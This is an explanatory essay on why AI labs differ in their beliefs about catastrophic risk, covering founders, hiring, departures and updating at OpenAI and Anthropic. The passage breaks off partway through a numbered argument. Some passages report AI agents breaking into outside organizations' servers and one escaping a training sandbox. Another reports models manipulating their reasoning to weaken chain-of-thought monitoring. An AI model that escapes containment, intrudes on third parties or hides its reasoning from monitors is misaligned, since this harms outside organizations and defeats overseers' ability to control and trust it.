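# Founders, hiring and departures as sources of AI labs' beliefs about catastrophe

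## How a company comes to hold a belief about catastrophe

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Many of their leaders and employees think that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale, and some estimate the probability. A person's catastrophe risk belief is the probability they assign to such an outcome, nicknamed "p(doom)" in the industry.

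AI leaders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, about 20%. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's most prominent AI scientist, considers such an outcome much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists the estimate of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, only as "above zero".

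This is odd, because the labs have much the same information. Their researchers read the same papers, come from the same graduate programmes and move between companies. In the summer of 2026 the labs even had the same kind of accident. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the startup Hugging Face's servers. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). By mid-September Amodei and Altman were both calling for slower development, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw no need for it. He argued that customers will refuse agents that don't do what they ask, so labs already have a strong reason to fix the problem (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide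 slowdown*, 2026).

One explanation for such differences is that people change their minds at different rates. Another is that each company keeps its founders' outlook, hires people who share it and loses those who don't.

These estimates are speculative. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who gives 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone offering such an estimate is making a wild guess, and Shendruk dismisses the estimates as hunches with percent signs. People also mean different things by "doom": some count only extinction, others the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Two leaders' estimates may therefore differ partly because they define the word differently. The lack of firm evidence arguably makes the second explanation more plausible, because colleagues have more room to influence an estimate when no data settle it.

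The premise that everyone reads the same papers is also only partly true. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Reading the arguments might produce worry, or worried people might seek out the arguments. The response rate was only about 10%, and the sample included only ten or so safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Still, the results suggest that the hiring pool contains distinct clusters of opinion, and that two labs could recruit from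 it in good faith and end up with quite different staff.

The six labs have different origins and owners:

- Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still controls the company, in which Microsoft holds a large stake.
- Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and outside investors have been able to buy its shares on the stock market since November 2026, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes.
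- Mark Zuckerberg and fellow students founded Meta, then called Facebook, in 2004, and he controls most of the votes in what is now a public company.
- Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google, whose parent company is Alphabet, bought it in 2014.
- Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in 1975, and the company, which has public shareholders, hired Suleyman in 2024 to run a new AI division.
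- Elon Musk and eleven others founded xAI in 2023, and Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired it in February 2026.

### Three things "the lab believes" can mean

The claim that Anthropic believes AI is dangerous could be about its staff as a whole, the few people who make its decisions, or its official statements.

Lab-level belief is the distribution of beliefs about catastrophic risk among a lab's staff. The usual summary is the mean, which counts every employee equally. A mean weighted by each person's power over decisions is closer to the view of those who decide, and it is the version that matters for what a lab builds. The public position is what the company says in its filings, blog posts and testimony.

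Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is an example of how these can differ. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that Amodei and six other founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so nobody can outvote them. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) points out that the seven exclude Mann, whom Anthropic still calls a cofounder, so who counts as a founder is itself a choice. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is probably the best single figure for the controlling founders' view of catastrophe, though it is his own figure and not the group's.

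The average belief among all staff is harder to estimate. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and two colleagues backed parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reproduces the posts. If Marks is right, staff are on average less concerned than the most senior employees. But he gave no figures, and people who lead safety teams are not a random sample of the staff, which also includes accountants and salespeople.

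Anthropic's public position appears in its share prospectus, which warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays the danger down quite a lot in that document to sound like a normal business. Coxon had made a similar complaint about individuals, that executives who express fear in private choose milder words for the press.

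A prospectus is a poor gauge of what a company believes. The company has reason to emphasise risks, because it must disclose whatever might hurt investors, but also reason to play them down, because it wants those investors to buy shares. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's prospectus and 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. But Anthropic's 93 pages also cover ordinary risks such as losing key staff.

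At Meta, by contrast, some employees seem more worried than their chief executive. Zuckerberg rejects a slowdown, but senior Meta researchers were among the more than 1,300 lab employees who signed a July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Coxon's resignation also drew warnings from people at DeepMind and OpenAI. "Meta isn't worried" therefore describes Zuckerberg's view, and is quite possibly false of many of his employees.

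### How an outlook gets in, stays in and changes

*Founder imprinting* is the lasting effect of founders' ideas and early choices on an organization, even after the founders leave. The clearest candidate at Anthropic is its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). That duty will still apply to managers who never met Amodei. *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*, a history of the German optics maker Zeiss from 1846 to 1990, includes formal rules among the channels of imprinting, along with early decisions, teaching and personal example.

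*Attraction* means that people apply to organizations whose outlook they share. *Attrition* means that people leave, mainly those whose outlook does not fit. Coxon's career may illustrate both. He worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote afterwards that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart while Anthropic's understood them well. If he moved because of that difference, his first departure was attrition at OpenAI and attraction at Anthropic. His second departure fits the scheme less well, because he shared Anthropic's fears and left over what it was doing in spite of them. A count of resignations does not separate such cases from those of people who left because they thought the fears were silly.

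*Hiring selection* is an organization choosing, on purpose or not, applicants who share its outlook. It can happen without a policy. For example, a manager at Anthropic might ask every candidate what could go wrong with superintelligence and prefer those with a long answer. She may only want to test how carefully people think, but she also selects people who worry about it. Attraction, hiring selection and attrition together make up *sorting*, which changes who works where without changing anyone's opinions. Organizational psychologists call their theory of this process attraction-selection-attrition.

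*Socialization* changes people's opinions after they join a company, as they take on the outlook of their colleagues. In a hypothetical case, an engineer joins Google DeepMind for the computing power and the pay, thinking the risk of catastrophe is about 1%. After two years of lunches with safety researchers, the engineer says 15%.

A person *updates* when they change a belief in response to evidence or argument. VandeHei and Allen, who had talked for months with dozens of people inside OpenAI and Anthropic, report that these people sounded increasingly spooked, and that the technology was improving faster than they had thought possible. This looks like updating, if the reporters were hearing from the same people throughout. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, may be another case. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human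 extinction warning* that Christiano "now sees" a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. The word "now" implies that his view changed, but without an earlier figure for comparison, the size of the change is unclear.

Socialization and updating are hard to separate, because colleagues also pass on good arguments. A rough test is whether the engineer would have moved from 1% to 15% at a different lab while seeing the same news. If not, the change came mostly from her colleagues.

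When a lab is compared at two dates, *stayers* are on the staff at both, *leavers* only at the first, and *entrants* only at the second. An *acqui-hire* is a deal that one company makes mainly to obtain another's staff. Microsoft made one in 2024, when it hired Suleyman and most of the staff of his startup, Inflection. Such a deal brings in a group of entrants at once, along with any outlook they already share.

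### Ten people

Take a lab with ten staff. Eight put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, which was also the typical answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The other two say 40%. The mean is

(8 × 5% + 2 × 40%) / 10 = 12%.

Suppose eight of a company's ten employees put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, and the other two put it much higher. If those two resign, the company's mean estimate falls by more than half, to 5%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

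If the two had instead stayed, read something reassuring and lowered their estimates to 5%, the mean would also have fallen from 12% to 5%. An outsider who saw only the two averages could not tell which had happened. The average can also stay the same while people's estimates change. If the two leave and some alarming event raises each of the remaining eight estimates from 5% to 12%, the mean is 12% both before and after.

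Departures can affect a company's decisions more than they affect its average estimate. If the two worried people had held half the power, the average weighted by power would have fallen from 22.5% (half of 40% plus half of 5%) to 5% when they left.

If they join a second lab where ten people all say 5%, its mean rises to 130/12, or about 10.8%. The second lab's mean is now higher than the first's instead of lower, while the mean across all twenty people stays at 8.5%. Such sorting can open or reverse a gap between labs without changing how worried people in the industry are on average.

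### What to look for

Each explanation leaves different traces.

| If this is the main cause | one should see | and this would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Founder imprinting | The outlook persists after the founders leave | The outlook soon follows that of new leaders |
| Sorting | Averages move as people join and leave; leavers already differed from stayers before they went | Stayers account for most of the change |
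| Socialization | Entrants start apart from their colleagues and drift towards them | Entrants keep the views they arrived with |
| Updating | The same people change when evidence arrives, in the same direction at every lab | Large shared events leave individual answers where they were |

Imprinting and sorting reinforce each other more than they compete, because founders pick the first hires, who then pick the next. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, derives this sort of persistence in a formal model, where shared beliefs arise through screening, self-sorting and joint learning and then survive turnover. Imprinting and sorting differ more from updating than from each other.

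Few labs offer a clean test of imprinting, because so many of the founders are still in charge. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Hassabis can each maintain an outlook by being there, and an outsider couldn't tell whether it could survive without them. Most of OpenAI's founders have left, but Altman remains, as does Zuckerberg at Meta after LeCun's departure.

In the summer of 2026, three labs reported the same kind of break-in within weeks of each other, which offered something like a test of how labs update their beliefs. Amodei and Altman drew one conclusion and Zuckerberg another, which counts against the view that shared evidence will bring the labs together. It isn't decisive, because people with very different starting beliefs can give the same event the same weight and still disagree widely. Zuckerberg's post was also no direct measure of his beliefs about the danger, since it was about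 remedies and gave no odds. Someone could think the danger considerable and a coordinated slowdown useless.

Marks reports that senior people at Anthropic are more worried than junior ones, which suggests a better test. In Van den Steen's model, shared beliefs are stronger among more important employees, so senior staff at a lab with worried founders should be more worried than junior staff. But senior staff may also see more of the unreleased models, and updating on those would produce the same pattern. The two explanations would lead to different patterns at a lab with an unworried founder, such as Meta. If founders and sorting are the cause, senior staff there should be less worried than junior staff. If the unreleased models are the cause, senior staff should be more worried there too.

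## OpenAI's departures and the staff who remained

OpenAI is the best place to test whether departures make a company less worried about catastrophe. Its safety researchers have left in large numbers, and, as Nolan notes, most of the public criticism from people resigning from AI labs has concerned OpenAI. In September 2026 its chief scientist called for the whole field to slow down, and in November two of its founders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people. This is not what one would expect from the common account, in which the worried people left in 2024 and a more uniform, more commercial staff remained.

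### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI had already lost one group of worried researchers in 2020 and 2021, when Anthropic's future founders left. In July 2023 it created a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Salib (2024) points out in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that this was a serious commitment, since computing is the company's main expense.

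Sutskever was meanwhile losing faith in Sam Altman, the chief executive. In the autumn of 2023 he sent fellow board members about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and notes, set to disappear after being read. He alleged that Altman had misled executives and the board, including about internal safety procedures. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever told one board member Altman was not the person who should have "his finger on the button". Amodei had compiled his own memos, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

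On 17 November 2023 the board fired Altman, saying it could not rely on him to be candid. Within days, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned after five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two outside directors who had pressed him on safety, lost their board seats, as did Sutskever.

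The letter measured support for Altman and for OpenAI's survival, and people who feared AI could want both. The 90% of staff who signed therefore can't be counted as unworried about catastrophe, or the other 10% as worried. Sutskever signed days after helping to fire Altman, and Miles Brundage, who worked on how prepared the world was for advanced AI, was among the first to sign. Employees also owned shares that would have lost much of their value if the company had fallen apart.

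Opinion may have differed by team. A paper on explaining what individual neurons in a language model do had nine authors still at OpenAI, and only five of them had signed when about 700 of their colleagues had. A random group of nine employees would include so few signers less than 1% of the time. But whoever made the comparison chose the paper, quite possibly because its authors already looked unusual, so the comparison doesn't prove much.

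### The exits and the dissolved teams

Departures increased in the spring of 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe left the AI governance team. In mid-May, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment almost immediately, ten months after launching it.

In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They asked for protection from retaliation and argued that, without effective government oversight, insiders are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. According to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, seven of them gave their names, and all the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. So silence from those who stayed is weak evidence that they weren't worried.

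On 25 September Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced that she was leaving, and two senior researchers left too. In October Brundage left, and OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

On the day Murati resigned, Altman announced a new team called Mission Alignment, led by the safety researcher Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026, moved its seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports. According to Data Phoenix, the team had explained the company's mission to the public and to employees, and had helped check that internal operations fitted it. Part of its job was therefore socialization,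 passing the founders' stated purpose on to people who had joined later.

OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment without losing the team's members, so the average belief among the company's staff did not change. Any effect would come later, through new hires who don't hear the team's message. By contrast, Superalignment's two leaders left OpenAI, and the company lost the people who had the standing to demand a fifth of its computing power.

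### Kokotajlo's count

Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, gave the best-known figure for that year's departures. In August he told Fortune that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 were left, as Goldman (2024) reports in *Exodus at OpenAI*. That means roughly 14 people, or 47%, had left. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up".

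Kokotajlo gave round numbers, four months after leaving, and still had friends inside the company. Goldman names eight people who left in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Kokotajlo makes eleven, so most of his fourteen are identifiable. It is harder to say who belongs among the thirty, because that depends on how AGI safety is defined. A narrower definition would leave out John Schulman, a cofounder on Goldman's list who had led much of the work of turning raw language models into ChatGPT.

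OpenAI did not dispute the number. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. No one published a departure rate for the rest of the company over the same months, so it's unclear how far the safety researchers' 47% exceeded normal turnover, though that rate would be high almost anywhere.

OpenAI as a whole grew from about 770 employees at the time of the board crisis to about 1,700 by October 2024. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, and if few of the new employees worked on AGI safety, the share of staff working on it fell from 3.9% to 0.9%. Growth alone would have cut the share to 1.8%, a slightly larger drop than the departures alone would have caused.

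Neither the departures nor the hiring could have changed the company's average belief very much. Suppose the thirty safety researchers had put the risk of catastrophe at 40% and everyone else had put it at 5%. The mean across 770 people would have been 6.4%. Losing fourteen of the thirty lowers it to 5.7%, and growing to 1,700 with newcomers who say 5% lowers it to 5.3%. The 40% and 5% are hypothetical, but the effect is small with any plausible numbers because there were so few safety researchers. If the departures changed what OpenAI did, it was probably because some of the people who left had held power. Sutskever, for example, had been chief scientist and had sat on the board that could fire Altman.

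### Why they left

People who left OpenAI gave several kinds of reasons, but few said simply that the risk of catastrophe was too high. That makes sense, since many had joined because they thought AI was dangerous, and it was their opinion of OpenAI that had changed.

Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. He thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for what would follow, so fear of catastrophe was part of his reason for leaving. He also told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks, and that the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what was appropriate to publish.

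Others said they were leaving for different work. Schulman went to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, and said a lack of support at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Brundage wanted to publish more freely and influence policy from outside the industry. Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems, left to help found a startup, Thinking Machines Lab. Kokotajlo suspected that many of the others who left agreed with him, but admitted he could not speak for all of them.

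The reasons people gave for leaving can mislead, especially those from the spring of 2024. Until that May, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Sutskever said in his public farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Six months earlier, he had sent the board a list of Altman's alleged habits that began with the word "Lying". He may have changed his mind since then or just been polite in his farewell.

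When a worried employee leaves, the average level of worry among the remaining staff falls whatever his reason, but what would have kept him depends on that reason. OpenAI could not have kept someone who thought the whole enterprise was too dangerous, but someone who left because he couldn't get computing time might have stayed if the company had kept its 20% computing pledge. Several of the best-documented exits look more like the second case, which suggests that the company's choices did much to determine who left.

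### Who refuses to join

An OpenAI employee who comments online as leogao writes that selection by belief starts before anyone is hired, because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Those who join and care a great deal often become very stressed and leave largely because of it. Leogao writes that most of the worried people who left felt sidelined or unhappy and chose to go. The only person OpenAI could be said to have fired for acting on such beliefs is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher who lost his job in April 2024, and leogao calls the circumstances complicated.

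This is the impression of one person who stayed. It's still useful, because leogao has no obvious reason to exaggerate how many people avoid the company, and counts of resignations leave out people who refused to join. There is also independent evidence of pressure on applicants. The essay *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* urged 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that many people worried about AI consult, to stop listing OpenAI's vacancies. It cited, among other reasons, the agreements not to criticise the company and reports from former employees that its safety culture was not on track to handle AGI. Advice like this mostly reaches people who are already worried, so if it works, OpenAI's applicants become less worried on average without OpenAI rejecting anybody.

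However, leogao does not think the result is a uniform company. OpenAI roughly doubled its headcount every year that leogao had been there, which fits the growth from 770 to 1,700. At that speed a culture splits into groups, as recruits from Google or Amazon bring their old employers' habits and cluster together. Leogao thinks most employees don't hold strong beliefs about where the technology is going, any more than most people at Amazon have strong beliefs about delivery drones.

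Doubling also shrinks the share of employees who count as "the staff who remained". If a company doubles every year for three years and nobody leaves, only one employee in eight was there at the start. If OpenAI kept up that pace after the board crisis, the great majority of its present staff joined after it. Their views depend on whom OpenAI attracted and hired, and the 2024 exits can have affected them only indirectly, by changing the company's reputation and who was left to interview them.

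Leogao describes employees who treat their work as just a job. Their attitude would also explain Coxon's complaint that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, even if none of them had changed their minds.

### Who runs safety now

OpenAI still has safety teams, but their leaders have kept changing. Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021, took over safety systems from Weng in 2024. In July 2026 he told colleagues that he was leaving, in the same week as Achiam, after a reorganization that brought the safety and research teams closer together. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reports that the safety teams now answer to Mia Glaese, who was already head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, took over Heidecke's job, at first as interim head.

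Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety work to play an earlier role in decisions about models. The arrangement may well achieve that, but it also means that the people who judge whether a model is safe answer to an executive who shares responsibility for research. The change put Glaese, who came from alignment, in charge of more people than before, which would be surprising if OpenAI were pushing alignment researchers out.

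Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, then left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left by mid-August after less than a year. None of the four is on record as leaving because of concerns about catastrophe. According to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), Achiam told staff that no single incident had prompted his decision, and he planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major lab.

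They also left when many other executives were leaving. Fortune (2026) reports the exit of Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, and also lists the head of the Sora video app, the vice president for science, a technology chief for business products, the head of enterprise sales and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, and cites a source who saw the changes as an overdue removal of weak leaders before the company goes public. That makes seven commercial, product or science leaders and four from safety and ethics. Safety leaders probably left at a higher rate, because there are fewer of them, but a list compiled by journalists is a poor basis for estimating rates. At least some of this turnover had nothing to do with beliefs about AI.

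OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models. It moved the team's first head to other work in July 2024 and later spread the team's work across several groups. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the team up. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that a spokesperson denied this, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper and OpenAI disagree about whether the team still exists, but they describe much the same arrangement. Neither gives the number of people doing the work, which would be more informative than the team's name.

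### Pachocki's essay

Jakub Pachocki is the best single test of the claim that the people worried about catastrophe left OpenAI. He has worked there since 2017. He resigned in protest the night the board fired Altman, came back when Altman did, and took over from Sutskever as chief scientist in May 2024.

In *An Alien Mind*, a long warning published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki (2026) expects from internal results that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He is concerned that nobody is prepared for the consequences. He sees generalization as the main difficulty, because the values developers teach a model in training may not carry over to situations unlike any it was trained on. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people but did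 other things that went against the spirit of their training.

OpenAI's main safeguard has been to read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. Developers grade only the final result, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. Pachocki reports that this safeguard is weakening because the reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people and other AIs, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

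Much of this could have come from the team that OpenAI dissolved in 2024. Pachocki gives no probability of catastrophe, so nobody can compare his views numerically with those of Sutskever or Kokotajlo. But the essay strongly suggests that Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, is also worried.

Pachocki's argument differs from Kokotajlo's on what OpenAI should do. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much more capable models quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. He says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that this does not make faster progress right for the whole field. OpenAI's behaviour fitted his aim of staying at the frontier better than his caution about faster progress across the field. It had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier, and on the same Sunday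 it announced that its research organization now used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports. It had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

### The proposal for limits

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a fellow founder, went further in public than they had before, writing that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence rather than let people lose control of the future by building it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles. The first is that labs should agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a lab should show that its safeguards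 are sufficient before it passes a threshold.

They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one with no bad goals, if it were far beyond their understanding, in a passage that Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Pachocki had proposed this the week before. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, an ability his essay describes as fading.

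Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs keep to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh on a document meant to open a negotiation, but OpenAI has committed to very little. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also opens by calling it imperative to continue building smarter AI.

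### New evidence, old worries or new incentives

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's leaders have changed their beliefs about the risk, which would fit the timing. In October 2025 the company aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. By June 2026 Altman and Pachocki expected only that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by then, alongside people, and they were calling for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder. The Hugging Face break-in followed in the summer. In September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It described this as "a real competitive cost", which makes the pause better evidence of its beliefs than a published post. But OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were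 unrelated to extinction, since few companies would want a third party to suffer a second break-in a few months before a share sale.

The main objection to the updating story is that the worry is old. Pachocki dates his own to mid-2023, when early results convinced him that reasoning models would work. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, trying to absorb the idea that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetimes and wondering how to alert others. He wrote this three years later, and people tend to remember having been right. But if his memory is accurate, he was already uneasy months before the board crisis and still sided with Altman.

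In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which argued for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and suggested that labs might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Altman's warnings go back further. The November 2026 proposal uses a different measure, but Altman and Brockman had put their names to the same basic idea three and a half years earlier. The change seems to be that they now expect to need it sooner. Pachocki's essay fits this reading, since its new element is his expectation that self-improvement is near.

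The incentives to speak also changed. In 2024 worried OpenAI employees signed "A Right to Warn" anonymously, but in July 2026 senior researchers there put their names to the staff letter on slowing automated AI development. An executive risks less by speaking once many colleagues have done so. A lab that has paused also has a commercial reason to want rules for everyone, and Altman and Brockman argue that cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules. However, in April 2026 Fortune (2026) described Brockman as the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. Critics mentioned this when OpenAI published an earlier set of policy ideas, and they could do so again.

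This makes the November proposal weak evidence about belief. Leaders who feared losing control of AI would have written it, but so might leaders who mainly wanted to restrain their rivals and reassure the public. Pachocki's essay is better evidence, because a company that only wanted to look responsible could have published something safer. Days after OpenAI released its most capable model, he admitted that the company's main method of monitoring its models was becoming less reliable.

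Fear of catastrophe remained at the top of OpenAI after the departures, but the company may have become more uniform in how much its people trusted it. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had tried to remove Altman, Leike had fought over computing power, and Kokotajlo had stopped trusting the leadership. Pachocki shares much of their concern about the technology, but he trusted Altman enough to resign for him and thinks OpenAI has to stay at the frontier. If the departures selected for anything, it was probably trust in OpenAI more than the probability people assigned to catastrophe. Someone who thinks the danger is 10% may leave because they consider OpenAI reckless, while a colleague who thinks it is 20% will stay because they consider OpenAI the safest company to face it.

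In 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the majority at a company and people's incentives shape which views seem reasonable there, so each lab naturally concludes that its winning the race would be good for humanity. A lab can reach that conclusion even when many of its leaders are frightened of what they are building.

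## Anthropic's founders, hiring and resignations

Anthropic's founders started from a similar conclusion, that a frontier lab run by people worried about catastrophe is better than one run by careless people. Selecting people by belief was unusually likely to work at Anthropic because the company began as a group who had left another lab together.

### The exit from OpenAI

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers, including his sister Daniela, eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. In remarks the firm quotes, Amodei traced the departures to a group inside OpenAI that had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT. The group had come to believe that models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers put more computing power into them. It also believed that computing power alone would not give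 a model good values, so alignment or safety work was needed too. He said the group's members trusted each other and left because they wanted to work together.

On this account, the founders both feared language models and expected scaling to keep improving them. People who expected the models to stall had little reason to fear them, and fear alone was little reason to start a lab without a belief in scaling, so the departure selected people who held both beliefs.

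One founder gave this account after the company had succeeded, and he doesn't mention a quarrel. There are hints of one in his memos and in his emphasis on how much the group trusted each other, which suggests that they trusted some other people less. The sorting explanation doesn't depend much on whether the quarrel or the idea came first, because either way about fifteen people with a similar outlook moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

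Amodei worried about large dangers before modern AI existed. A profile in Huxiu's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026) describes him worrying about the millennium bug in high school. As a Caltech student in 2003, he urged his classmates to protest against the coming Iraq war so that they would not become technicians without morals. His disposition in 2003 did not come from evidence about language models, though a writer who knows how his career turned out can always find such anecdotes.

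In November 2023, after firing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board offered to make Amodei chief executive or to merge with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, describes this as the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made to signal his credibility. That may overstate the sacrifice, since accepting would have meant giving up a company he controlled for one whose staff were threatening to leave. But his refusal kept the two groups apart at the one moment when they might have merged.

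### The founders' hold on the company

All seven of Anthropic's founders remain at the company. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, names the two Amodeis and their five fellow founders as the only initial members of the entity that holds the founders' majority of the shareholder votes. Dina lists the five as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whose status as an eighth founder is disputed, also remains and jointly heads the company's experimental arm.

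Dina reports that each of the seven founders may name successors, in a confidential, ranked list, to vote in their place after they leave. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and that it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. He adds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have a special class of share for a few such votes, so the beliefs of ordinary staff could decide who controls the company.

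### Why people build something they fear

Dubach, who drew on about 25 hours of interviews with Amodei, describes a founding argument in two halves. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reach the frontier, so they had better be there. Once they are, competition over safety will pull their rivals upward in a "race to the top". Step by step, the argument is:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI even if cautious people refuse to.
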